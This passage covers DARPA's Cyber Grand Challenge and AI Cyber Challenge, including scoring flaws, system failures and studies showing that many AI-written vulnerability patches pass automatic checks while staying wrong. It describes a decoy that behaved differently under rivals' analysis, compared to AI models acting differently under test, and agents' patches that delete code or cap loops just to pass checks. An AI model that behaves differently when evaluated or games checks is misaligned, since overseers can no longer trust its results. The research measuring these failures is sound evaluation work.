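| System | Services never successfully attacked | Services successfully attacked | Net effect of defending |
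|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

Five of the seven machines would have scored higher without defending. The figure for Mechanical Phish is close to Team Shellphish's own estimate that never patching would have gained it 12,613 points, which is some reason to trust both calculations. Every machine gained points by defending the services that rivals attacked, but most lost far more by defending services that nobody managed to break into. Xandra gained the most on attacked services but lost almost as much on the others. Davidson reports that a rival got past its defenses only once, on one service for one round.

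### A failure rate that did not carry over

Team Shellphish had considered waiting to patch a service until a rival broke into it. It thought patching at that moment would be ideal, but it could not reliably tell when a break-in had happened. A crash might mean an attack or just a bug, and replaying the recorded traffic often did not reproduce what had happened. Team Shellphish suspected that Xandra had some way of telling, because that system lost slightly fewer rounds to attacks than Mechanical Phish did, despite losing more services.

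Shellphish based its strategy on an estimate of how many services its rivals would break into. If they were going to break into most of them, patching everything made sense. Machines had crashed about 70% of the programs in the qualifier, and Shellphish's own system was exploiting about the same share of DARPA's practice programs, so the team assumed that the final would be similar. The actual figure was 20 of 82, or 24%. Part of the gap arose because the qualifier counted crashes, while the final required control of the program or theft of its data.

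The second estimate concerned the patches. Before the final, Team Shellphish tested its patching on every qualifier program that DARPA had released, compiled in many ways. Fewer than 2% of the patches broke the program or pushed its performance below 85%, the level at which the team planned to withdraw a patch. The team was so confident in this result that it decided not to test individual patches during the final.

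In the final, Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 services and had to withdraw 17 of those patches, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. The expected failure rate of 2% would have meant one or two failures, so bad luck cannot explain the actual rate of 22%. The 2% figure was probably accurate for the qualifier programs, which the team had used while building its patching system. Compiling those programs differently only gave the team more versions of the same code. The final's programs were new and contained situations the system had never had to handle.

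False alarms may have prompted a few of the 17 withdrawals, because the contest's performance measurements were unreliable, but each withdrawal caused another round of downtime. A timing bug also made the machine submit some patches twice. In all, it made 107 submissions and lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone. Team Shellphish called its strategy "unequivocally the wrong choice."

Patching was certainly wrong with those patches, but fuzyll's totals suggest that it could have worked with better ones. One flawless patch for each of the 82 services would have lost about 16,400 points to downtime, while preventing all 259 successful attacks would have gained up to 25,900. The patches would have had to arrive early and work nearly every time.

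Other machines failed in simpler ways. Price and colleagues describe one that sensibly patched only services that rivals had broken into, but left those patches in place even when they reduced a service's availability to zero. It did this because, at the last minute, its builders had removed the code that responded to poor availability.

### What the measurements missed

The organizers wanted machines to repair the specific flaw, as a programmer would. A generic defense adds protection throughout a program without anyone locating the flaw. In the reading list example, a specific repair adds the missing check on the position, while a generic defense might check everything the program sends out and block anything that looks like secret data. Generic defenses usually take extra time and memory, so Price and colleagues expected the availability score to discourage them.

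The contest's programs were too small for performance scoring to work well. Some used so little memory that adding a single page (the smallest block a program can request) might have reduced the availability score to zero, even for a good patch. To leave some room, the organizers padded every program with a PDF file and a calculation that read the whole file at the start, neither of which the service needed. The teams noticed, and their machines removed the padding and used the freed memory and time for generic defenses. Mechanical Phish also sped up programs that the organizers had compiled without the usual optimizations. Many patched programs ended up using less time or memory than the originals, so the scores showed no overhead from patching.

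This makes it hard to say how much the machines actually repaired. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the contest's data archive, states that the competitors' software automatically "detected and fixed" flaws. Thompson (2018), in *Reverse Engineering in Reverse*, concludes that the machines found and exploited specific flaws without patching them, and that attack and defense were largely separate. Thompson's account is more convincing because he examined the attacks individually, and because Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say that their patches used no knowledge of the flaw. A generic defense that stops an attack is still worth having, but the flaw remains for anyone who finds a way around the defense.

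Services also interfered with each other because each team's services ran on a shared computer, where a slow one could make the others look slow. When Mechanical Phish patched one service in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched services collapsed. The machine classified its patches as bad and withdrew all of them, which caused another round of downtime and removed the protection. Over rounds 40 to 42, it scored about 4,900 points less than a machine that did nothing would have. Two other teams told Team Shellphish they had seen the same kind of interference.

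One machine's attacks may have taken advantage of this. After scoring, they left the victim's computer stuck in an endless loop, which could slow down unrelated services. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this changed anyone's score.

*CGC Wrapup Video* (Wiens, 2017) describes a decoy used by Rubeus, the machine built by Raytheon's Deep Red team. When a rival broke into a service, Rubeus replaced it with a version that had an extra, very easy flaw. This version checked what kind of processor it was running on, so that the easy flaw was reachable on the systems rivals used for analysis but not on the contest's own machines. Some rivals dropped working attacks to go after the decoy, which could never score. Rubeus then collected full security points for a service that was still vulnerable.

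The rivals' analysis correctly described how the program behaved while they examined it, but not how it ran in the contest. The same problem arises with AI models that behave differently under test. The trick brought its author little benefit, however. Thompson (2018), in *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event*, found that the code controlling the decoy appeared to have a bug, which crashed the services many times and lowered their availability. In Davidson's table, Rubeus gained only 473 points by defending the services that rivals attacked.

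The decoy also exploited consensus evaluation, which relied on machines studying each other's patches. Several teams planted back doors in their patched programs in case rivals copied them, but none did. Mechanical Phish added code that froze a common analysis tool, and during the final that code also froze the organizers' display. Team Shellphish considered rivals' patched programs too dangerous to analyze in depth. Price and colleagues found no case of a machine exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident. That could mean the patches introduced few new flaws or, equally, that hardly anyone looked properly.

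### The organizers' defense

A machine that did nothing would have scored zero in the qualifier, because the qualifier tested every patch against the challenge authors' attacks. Price and colleagues dropped those attacks for the final. They expected machines to keep changing their programs, and thought that an attack written for the original program would rarely work after the first round. This concern is reasonable, because a fixed set of attacks would have made weak patches look good, whereas rivals could at least adapt their attacks.

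But the change meant that only the competing machines tested the services, and they could not break into most of them. If the organizers had also run a working attack against every unpatched service in every round, a machine that did nothing would have earned at most 142,200 points. Price and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that using the authors' attacks in the final might have given teams more reason to defend and shown more of what their patching could do.

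In the do-nothing analysis, fuzyll nevertheless defends the contest's design, arguing that it was meant to reward machines that could analyze a flaw well enough to both exploit and repair it. On this view, doing nothing scored well because the task was hard and the machines were incomplete. The 62 services that nobody broke into support this argument. Against stronger attackers, doing nothing would have scored much worse under the same rules.

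Team Shellphish also thought that patches needed to carry some penalty, because a trivial change can easily break an attack. Price and colleagues also penalized patches because a team could otherwise have protected itself by constantly replacing its programs. They maintain that the scoring encouraged teams to build systems that could prove and patch flaws in programs they had never seen, and that it met, in many respects, its aims of being fair, realistic, fully automatic and resistant to collusion.

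They advise future organizers to look for flaws in the scoring rules before the contest by imagining a team that only defends, one that only attacks and one that does nothing, then checking what each would score. They had done this themselves in a worked example for the final with two teams. When neither team attacks, a team that does nothing gets the same score as one with a perfect defense. So they knew that defending would gain nothing where there were no attacks, but they did not foresee how often attacks would be absent.

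They also advise against measuring elapsed time, which they had included to capture the delay from network filters. Small scheduling variations could change the result for a short program, and the organizers had to move their whole infrastructure to a different operating system to get repeatable measurements. Most teams avoided network filters anyway, partly because they could not predict the penalty.

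Price and colleagues most clearly regret the secrecy. They hid the details of the performance measurements to stop teams from gaming them, and offered practice sessions instead. Those sessions came without warning, usually lasted about half an hour, and sometimes gave incorrect information. DARPA acknowledged in its *Event FAQ* (2016) that until late March 2016, the practice system applied a maximum to the reported performance values where it should have applied a minimum. Some teams drew the wrong conclusions about what the organizers were measuring. The secrecy also failed to prevent gaming, because teams could discover during practice that removing the PDF made room for a generic defense.

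## 2023–2025: the AI Cyber Challenge and real open-source software

The systems in the 2016 contest defended small compiled programs written only for that contest. In 2023, DARPA launched a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, built around software that people use, including the download tool curl, the network analyzer Wireshark and PDFBox, a Java library for handling PDF files. The new systems received source code in C or Java and could use large language models, which the 2016 teams did not have.

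Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, starting on June 26, 2025. DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on August 8. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the organizers' database, count 48 scored challenges from 24 projects ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in them, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models during the final.

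In 16 of the challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project. The other 32 imitated a proposed change to the code, and a flaw counted only if the change introduced or exposed it. According to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the time limit was 12 hours for a whole project and six for a change. A system might have to handle eight challenges at once.

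### A patch worth three times a proof

Each scored challenge came with at least one test harness, a small program that passes inputs to one part of the project. A flaw counted only if an input sent through a harness made the program crash. Endless loops and exhausted memory could also count as crashes.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) awarded up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability (PoV) and up to 6 for a patch. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline. A system could earn up to 4 more points by correctly stating which patch fixed which PoV, but lost points for wrong pairings. Proving a flaw, patching it and linking the two could therefore earn up to 12 points, compared with 2 for the proof alone. Judging whether a report from an automatic code checker was genuine earned up to 1 point.

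Wrong submissions reduced everything else that the system had earned on the same challenge. The organizers multiplied its total by

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A system with half its submissions wrong lost only about 6%, but one with 80% wrong lost 41%. Extra PoVs for the same flaw carried no penalty, while extra patches did.

Under these rules, a system that did nothing scored zero, and patching no longer caused downtime. The rules also banned the kind of generic defense that had made the 2016 results hard to interpret. For example, a system was not allowed to fix a flaw in how a program frees memory by deleting every instruction that frees memory.

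Each patch had to stop every PoV that any team or the organizers had produced for the same flaw. A team's PoVs could therefore defeat a rival's patch, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes. This is a much better check than rerunning only the PoV that prompted the patch. But no system attacked another. The systems never received their rivals' patches, so they aimed all their PoVs at the unpatched program, and none of these was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the particular defense.

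### What the systems found

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first said it had planted 70, which made the discovery and patch rates 77% and 61%. It later corrected the total to 63, which raised them to 86% and 68%. The 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although the corrected announcement describes it as a share of the flaws identified. The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

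These rates can be calculated only because the organizers planted the flaws and could count them, and even their first count was off by seven. The same rates can't be calculated for ordinary software because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The improvement is large, but the two rounds were different tests. The semifinal drew on only five projects, and a system could score for a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed. The organizers dropped that requirement for the final.

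The totals also pool seven systems, and no single system proved more than 43 flaws.

| System (team) | Approach | Score | Flaws proved | Correct patches | Spending (language models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | Many independent methods side by side | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $103,300 ($29,400) |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | Fixed workflows with mid-priced models | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $39,600 ($21,100) |
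| RoboDuck (Theori) | Language models direct most of the work | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $31,800 ($11,500) |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain) | 23 simple model-driven strategies | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $75,400 ($12,200) |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 53 components covering most known techniques | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $57,800 ($2,900) |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | Mostly traditional fuzzing | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $39,800 ($1,100) |
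| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | Fuzzing, with several models for analysis and patching | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 ($600) |

The flaw counts come from Kim and colleagues and may include a few flaws that nobody planted, because those also earned points. The patch counts are calculated from the submission totals and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues.

DARPA announced 18 unplanted flaws, or zero-days, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, 12 of them patched. The number probably rose because people kept checking the systems' findings for months. *Hack to the Future*, which Woeste wrote for the organization that coordinated the reports to maintainers, describes 27 candidate issues, all of which engineers reproduced.

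Maintainers did not consider some of the 27 to be security problems. The documentation of POI, a Java library for Office files, warns users to expect any type of exception (an error that interrupts the program) when it processes a document, so an input that causes one is not a vulnerability by the project's standards. Deciding whether a crash matters can therefore require knowing what the program is for, even though detecting the crash does not. Other projects had already fixed their flaws, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found one flaw earlier.

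### What $152 paid for

DARPA's announcement put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Program manager Carney's slides for the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, define a task as one successful PoV, patch, report assessment or bundle (a set of linked submissions), so the $152 is not an average per challenge or per flaw.

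The slides put total spending on computing and language models at $359,000. At an average of $152 per success, that implies about 2,360 successes. But the tables in Zhang and colleagues contain only about 590 submissions after duplicates are removed, of which about 430 were correct. DARPA may have counted duplicates. Lacrosse submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw, and if DARPA counted them all, one malfunctioning system roughly halved the average cost.

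Spending per flaw is a better basis for comparison with bounties. Excluding Lacrosse, the teams spent about $900 to $2,700 per proven flaw. The top three spent about $1,600 to $3,300 per correct patch. These amounts are still low compared with many bounties, but they exclude the cost of building the systems, preparing the harnesses and checking the results. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that each finalist received $2 million for a further year of development.

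### Full disks and a submission bug

Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than second-place Buttercup. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether the systems kept running.

Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on but stopped gaining many points after the third and fourth of the contest's seven phases. A Wireshark challenge in the third phase probably triggered the slowdown. Its 47 harnesses each took up about 21 gigabytes once compiled, or roughly a terabyte in all, so a system that did not manage its disk space carefully could fill the disk and crash. Zhang and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because the teams sent the organizers only selected logs.

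Other failures have clearer causes. BugBuster proved 41 flaws, more than any system except Atlantis, but it lost most of its patch points to a bug in how it submitted patches and finished sixth. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Artiphishell ran with the wrong budget setting for language models, among other problems.

Atlantis also failed. It produced nothing on the POI challenges, which contained seven planted flaws, but kept sending the organizers the routine signal that it was running. Someone who saw only that signal and an empty list of findings could have concluded that the code had no flaws.

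The winners also came close to a much worse failure. Team Atlanta describes a line of code meant to stop Atlantis from patching test harnesses by excluding any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the deadline, the team ran a last test on projects with "ossfuzz" in their names, realized that Atlantis would not patch anything in them, and fixed the line. None of the projects in the final had such a name, but the team could not have known that beforehand.

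Team Atlanta had planned for failures by building several bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible. One of them, Atlantis-Multilang, avoided modifying programs when compiling them, which made it less likely to break on an unfamiliar project. According to Kim and colleagues, it produced 84 of the 118 PoVs that passed the contest's automatic check. This supports the team's emphasis on robustness, but Multilang had the largest language-model budget of any module, and the logs behind these figures are incomplete.

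Only 44% of RoboDuck's submissions were correct, and it lost 16.3 points in accuracy penalties. Without the penalties, it would have finished ahead of Buttercup and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. Most of its errors came in bursts on a few challenges.

Carney says in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025) that the scoreboard accurately reflects how the teams performed in the contest but not what their systems could do. Zhang and colleagues similarly think that a high score shows a system's methods worked, while a low one could result from weak methods, an outage or a bad strategy.

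### What ordinary tools could do alone

The scores did not show how capable the systems were, so Zhang and colleagues measured how difficult the flaws were. They ran ordinary fuzzing, without language models, on each harness that led to a planted flaw. They did three runs, each using 16 processor cores for up to six hours. Fuzzing proved 34 of the 63 flaws. It proved 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow strict formats such as XML.

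They also gave a PoV for each flaw to two patching tools based on language models. Between them, the tools correctly patched 36 of the flaws. The researchers conclude that a system that applied such standard methods reliably could have finished in the top three.

The laboratory conditions were easier than the contest. The researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses they knew to be worth testing, whereas the contest had 301, and the patching tools did not have to find vulnerabilities first. The conclusion is therefore about what a system could have achieved if the rest of it had also worked, and most of the finalists had trouble with those other parts.

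The organizers made some flaws easy on purpose. Their notes show that they meant the flaws in Wireshark, the operating-system component systemd and the network tool shadowsocks mainly to test patching and duplicate recognition. These three projects contained 21 of the 63 flaws and appeared in the third phase or later. Atlantis built most of its lead in those phases, when several rivals were failing.

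The researchers were not independent of the contest. They include members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, as well as staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organized the contest for DARPA. Team Atlanta, the winner, helped pay for the study, and the fuzzer and one of the two patching tools came from its work. However, the main finding is not especially flattering to Team Atlanta, because it is that much of the team's lead came from rivals' breakdowns. Other teams' published accounts of their own failures support this finding.

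### What language models added

The finalists together proved 22 flaws that the laboratory fuzzing had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Six of the seven systems each proved at least seven of these.

Language models can help because they can read a program's source code. In the library example, a fuzzer had to guess an eight-digit staff code before it could reach the reading list. A model can work out from the source how the program checks the staff code and write an input that passes. The contest had many similar obstacles, including compressed data. Random changes to a compressed file usually corrupt it, so the program never gets to the contents. When the teams used models to generate inputs for fuzzing, most had the model write a short script that builds the input. Such a script can assemble the contents first and then compress them.

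Models were especially useful when a challenge came with a specific code change, which narrowed the search. These challenges accounted for 15 of the 22 flaws. Atlantis and BugBuster also had a traditional technique for steering a fuzzer toward the changed code, but in these challenges it did not lead them to any flaw that the other systems missed.

The evidence that language models were decisive is indirect, because nobody reran the systems with the models switched off. It is fairly strong for Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, whose bug-finding consisted mostly of ordinary fuzzing plus language models. BugBuster is a reason for caution, because it proved 13 more flaws than Buttercup while spending only $1,100 on models, compared with Buttercup's $21,100. BugBuster used models in bug-finding only for supporting jobs such as generating starting inputs.

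All of this describes mid-2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues note that models became much better at finding and repairing flaws in early 2026, so some of the limits below may no longer hold.

### The flaws that no system proved

The finalists missed nine of the 63 planted flaws. The counts in Zhang and colleagues imply that plain fuzzing proved two of those nine in the laboratory and that nothing proved the other seven.

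Two of the seven were in curl. To trigger them, an input had to have the right value after several steps of scrambling or encryption, and the models' small errors added up along the way. Yet in *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), curl's lead developer describes the flaws planted in curl as "rather straight forward" and suspects that many current tools could find them. Three of those flaws were nearly the same mistake, in code for network protocols that the organizers had invented. Both assessments can be right, because a mistake may be obvious to someone reading the code but still hard to prove when the proof requires an input that reaches it.

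The developer had heard that the organizers' general idea was to put old, real flaws back into the code, and wondered why they had not done so for curl. A likely reason, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that language models might have seen the old flaws and their fixes in training, so the organizers wrote mostly new flaws inspired by real ones. This kept models from relying on memorized answers but made the test less realistic. Some of the planted flaws were backdoors labeled with the word "flag", as in a hacking game, and the right patch was to delete them.

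Other unproved flaws were in PDFBox, where one harness led to six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. Hangs look much alike from outside, so the systems tended to treat different ones as duplicates. A flaw that hangs the program early also keeps the fuzzer from reaching deeper code. The systems could all write patches, but none tried temporarily patching the early flaw so that the search could continue past it.

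Other failures occurred because systems lacked the necessary tools. One flaw in the video decoder dav1d was an arithmetic overflow that AddressSanitizer does not detect. Several teams had included the sanitizer that detects it, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

### Judging that a flaw is absent

The report-checking task was the only part of the contest that awarded points for correctly stating that a flaw was absent. The organizers sent out 13 reports like those automatic code checkers produce. Eight described real flaws and five were false.

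Atlantis and Buttercup accepted a report if they had a PoV that matched it. A missing PoV did not show that a report was false, so they left unmatched reports unanswered. Atlantis still accepted two of the false reports. BugBuster and Artiphishell asked a language model for a verdict and judged ten and nine of the 13 reports correctly, respectively. A system that called every report genuine would have been right on eight. Thirteen reports are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results give little reason to trust the 2025 models' judgments that code was free of a particular flaw.

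### What the contest left out

In every scored challenge, someone had already decided which parts of the program to test and written a harness for them. The organizers did not score five other challenges, which had no harness. The 86% discovery rate therefore applies to planted flaws that caused a crash and that an existing harness could reach. It does not show how many flaws the systems would find in code without a harness, or how they would handle flaws that cause no crash, such as a missing permission check that lets one user read another's files.

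Writing harnesses takes substantial work, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests have the systems write them and handle whatever build process a project uses. AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive*, which links to the code of all seven finalist systems, also includes SHERPA, a separate tool that generates harnesses automatically.

The contest also did not let systems study and attack each other's patches. The 2016 contest allowed this, but hardly any systems did it in depth. Zhang and colleagues suggest both this and cooperation between systems as formats for future contests. They also suggest evaluating whether patches are semantically correct. In this contest, the organizers had no automatic way to tell whether a patch had changed behavior that the functional tests did not cover, so they relied on people to review the patches after the round.

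## Patches that pass automatic checks and are still wrong

People had to review the competition's patches because the automatic checks test for much narrower things than whether a flaw is fixed. A bad patch can build successfully, stop the PoV from working and pass the project's own tests.

### What each check leaves out

A successful build shows only that the compiler accepts the new code. A program still builds after someone deletes the entire faulty feature.

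Rerunning the PoV shows that one input no longer triggers a crash, but it doesn't show why. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that Buttercup wrote for nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic. The patch stopped an overflow by deleting all the code that extracts details of encrypted connections, much as GenProg's patches had removed features a decade earlier. The PoV may also have failed to run, perhaps because the test harness broke. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore records such runs as inconclusive and gives the patch no credit for them.

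A project's tests cover what its developers thought to test, which often doesn't include the code around an undiscovered flaw. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, had AI agents patch 112 past flaws in 84 projects. For each of three models, 95% to 97% of the patches passed the existing tests. The researchers then ran the tests that each project's developers had added when they fixed the flaw themselves, and many more patches failed.

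One example is PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. The developers corrected the condition that checks the endpoints' types. A more defensive patch would raise an error unless both endpoints were text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all the old tests, but the defensive patch breaks a combination that PHP deliberately allows, such as the number 9.9 with a "0" stored as text. The developers' new test catches the mistake because it includes that combination.

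*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes checks that replay inputs as complete but not sound, because they also accept some wrong patches.

### What the reviewers found

Zhang and colleagues measured how often wrong patches pass automatic checks by reviewing the patches that the two tools in their laboratory test wrote for the 63 planted flaws. One tool was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches the code and writes a patch. For each flaw, a tool received a working PoV, the sanitizer's report and the crash trace (the list of functions running when the program crashed). It had three runs, with up to three patches in each. Human reviewers then examined the patches that passed the build, the PoV and the functional tests, and two experts cross-checked the verdicts. The review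 took about one person-week per tool.

Claude Code's repairs passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but the experts judged 20 of them (38%) wrong. MultiRetrieval's passed for 57 flaws, and the experts judged 26 (46%) wrong. These figures appear to count flaws rather than individual patches, because the remaining 33 and 31 match the number of flaws the researchers say each tool fixed in at least one of its three runs. If so, a patch picked at random would be wrong at least as often.

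The stronger competition systems had lower error rates than the laboratory tools. Atlantis submitted 37 patches, of which 6 (16%) were wrong, and Buttercup submitted 24, of which 5 (21%) were wrong. These numbers are small, and the comparison is uneven because the competition systems chose which patches to submit, while the laboratory tools had to attempt every flaw. On the other hand, the competition patches also had to stop PoVs from rival teams.

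All 11 of Artiphishell's patches were correct, but that is a small sample. A system whose patches are wrong one time in five would still get all 11 right about 9% of the time. Artiphishell also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and usually waited at least an hour before submitting, which gave weak patches time to fail. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to this strict filtering and to the particular challenges the system patched, and don't conclude that it had solved the problem.

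Only 20 of RoboDuck's 63 patches (32%) and 14 of FuzzingBrain's 60 (23%) were correct, but these rates are a poor guide to how often either system would be wrong about a new flaw. Most of the errors came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because parallel processes submitted patches without checking for duplicates. A system that misunderstands one flaw and submits 20 versions of the same bad patch is counted as wrong 20 times.

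### How the patches go wrong

Zhang and colleagues sort the laboratory tools' wrong patches into five kinds.

| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong root cause | PDFBox | It limits the number of passes through an endless loop and leaves the cause of the loop in place |
| Incomplete fix | PDFBox's handling of XML | It turns on some protections against malicious files but omits a critical one |
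| Changed function | libavif, an image library | It stops the crash but gives the edges of images the wrong colors |
| New bug | systemd | It removes a call that releases memory, so the program leaks memory |
| Missing domain knowledge | Wireshark | It trusts the length that a packet states for itself, which an attacker can choose |

Wrong patches seem to fail most often by changing the program's normal behavior. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) classifies 145 wrong patches by newer agents, some under more than one heading. In 55 cases, the patch altered or broke normal behavior. In 38, it treated the symptom, and in 28, it added a check that was too weak. As an example of broken behavior, several agents correctly added a check for a missing value but made the function return early, which skipped the rest of its work. Such a patch removes the vulnerability,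 but the maintainers would still have to reject it.

Where agents make their edits helps explain symptom patches. Shen and colleagues examined patches by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol on an existing set of 300 flaws. Codex edited a function on the crash trace in 81% of cases, and in 64% of the 92 cases where developers had fixed the flaw outside that trace. An agent that adds a check where the program crashed will usually pass the PoV, so it has little reason to search further.

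Flaws are generally harder to fix when the fix lies outside the crash trace. *Prism* (2026) reports that a system of several cooperating agent teams fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. The system fixed 13 of the 21 flaws where the fix lay outside the trace and 64 of the other 71.

### An endless loop, stopped after 20 steps

Suppose the library's catalog contains cross-references. The entry for Mark Twain reads "see Clemens", and the program follows such references until it reaches an entry that lists books. Then someone mistakenly creates an entry for Clemens that reads "see Twain". When a visitor looks up either name, the program loops between the two entries forever, and a fuzzer reports a hang.

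An agent repairs this by making every search stop after 20 steps. The program builds, and the PoV, a search for Twain, now finishes at once. The project's tests also pass, because they follow chains of only two or three references.

The patch is still wrong in two ways. A legitimate chain of 25 references now stops before it reaches the books. A search for Twain still goes in circles, and after 20 steps the program returns whichever entry it is on as the answer. The right repair is to record the entries already visited and report an error when one comes up again. Because the catalog is finite, every search then either reaches some books or reports an error, and legitimate chains of any length still work.

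A check could expose the bad patch only by comparing what the program returns with what it should return. More PoVs or fuzzing for hangs would not expose it, because the program now stops following any circle of references after 20 steps.

Zhang and colleagues found that limits of this kind were a common mistake in patches for four flaws that made PDFBox or POI hang. None of the finalists and neither of the two laboratory tools ever patched any of the four correctly. Most patching systems work backwards from the crash trace, and a hang gives them little to start from.

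### More proofs and more fuzzing

Extra PoVs catch many incomplete fixes. Shen and colleagues built a test of 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects, choosing flaws whose correct fix lies off the crash trace. For each flaw, they fuzzed for ten minutes with small variations on the original PoV, which found a median of 33 additional crashing inputs, and for another ten minutes more broadly, which found a median of four. The three best agents each stopped more than 97% of the original PoVs, but their pass rates fell to between 76% and 82% when their patches also had to stop the additional inputs.

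The researchers then ran harmless inputs through each patched program and compared its output with that of a correctly patched version. This comparison and the project's tests together reduced the best agents' scores to between 57% and 59%. Without the comparison, scores would have been about eight percentage points higher on average. The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that only the comparison had rejected, and none had fixed the flaw.

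This is a strong result, but the method needs a correct patch to compare against. Someone repairing a new flaw doesn't have one and can only compare the patched program with the vulnerable one. That comparison is weaker because a correct patch sometimes has to change the output. Even with the full set of checks, about 7% of the accepted patches from Codex and from Atlantis only partly fixed the cause.

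The competition offers only weak evidence about these remedies. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems used several PoVs, fuzzing after the patch, or a language model that reviewed the patch. But RoboDuck also tested its patches against every PoV it had, and most of those patches were still wrong. Nobody reran the systems with one of these checks switched off.

### Attacking the patch

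Of the competition systems, Artiphishell did the most to attack its own patches, with five minutes of fuzzing. P2Patch attacks the patched program as a central part of every repair. One AI agent writes a PoV and another patches the program. The first agent then looks for a different way to trigger the same vulnerability in the patched version. If it succeeds, the patch must block the new PoV as well as the earlier ones. These attacks adapt to the patch, unlike the PoVs that the competition used to check patches.

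Iranmanesh and colleagues tried this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original PoV. Across four models, the share ranged from 31% to 47%. The researchers did not automatically check how much the new attacks differed from old ones, so some may be close variants.

To test whether the extra rounds improved the final patches, the researchers wrote attacks by hand and hid them from the agents. Patches written in a single pass blocked an average of 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks. P2Patch's patches blocked 84.7%, but cost $2.09 per vulnerability instead of $0.45. Most of the gain came from attacking the patched program, and less from having a PoV at the start.

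Four runs were still producing new attacks when they reached the four-round limit. If the attacker finds nothing, that only means this agent failed to find an attack within its budget. Iranmanesh and colleagues call the result "bounded hardening, not proof."

Their study also gives some idea of how often human patches fall short. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, the researchers could write an attack that still worked after the official fix. For example, the 2016 fix to plexus-utils, a Java library, stopped the reported attack but left a close variant open for more than nine years. Maintainers might not accept every one of these gaps as part of the original vulnerability, although later official changes closed 14 of them. Even so, comparing the AI tools' error rates with a human rate of zero would be a mistake. P2Patch's patches blocked 62.5% of the attacks that the official fixes had missed,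 compared with 42.1% for the single-pass patches.

### Judges and groups of agents

Three of the seven finalists asked a language model whether a patch addressed the real cause of the flaw. There is little evidence on how often a model judges a single patch correctly, but better evidence that it can choose between patches. Team Atlanta collected patches for the same flaw from several agents and asked a model to pick the best of those that had passed the automatic checks. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, the selected patches were right more often than any single agent's in almost every comparison, and tied with the best agent's in the rest. Using more than three candidates did not reliably improve the results.

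A correct patch often looks simpler next to one that adds redundant checks or changes unrelated code, which may be why choosing between patches is easier than judging one alone. But the model in this experiment had to choose one of the patches, so it could not help when all of them were wrong.

Combining agents carelessly can make the results worse. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of Atlantis that wrote its patches. It accepted the first patch that passed the automatic checks. During development, some agents quickly produced patches that deleted a function or returned early, and when all the agents ran at the same time, those patches were often accepted first. The developers so made each group of agents take turns, starting with the ones most likely to be right. In the competition final, PatchIsland's patch for one zero-day in PDFBox was identical to the one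 the maintainer later adopted.

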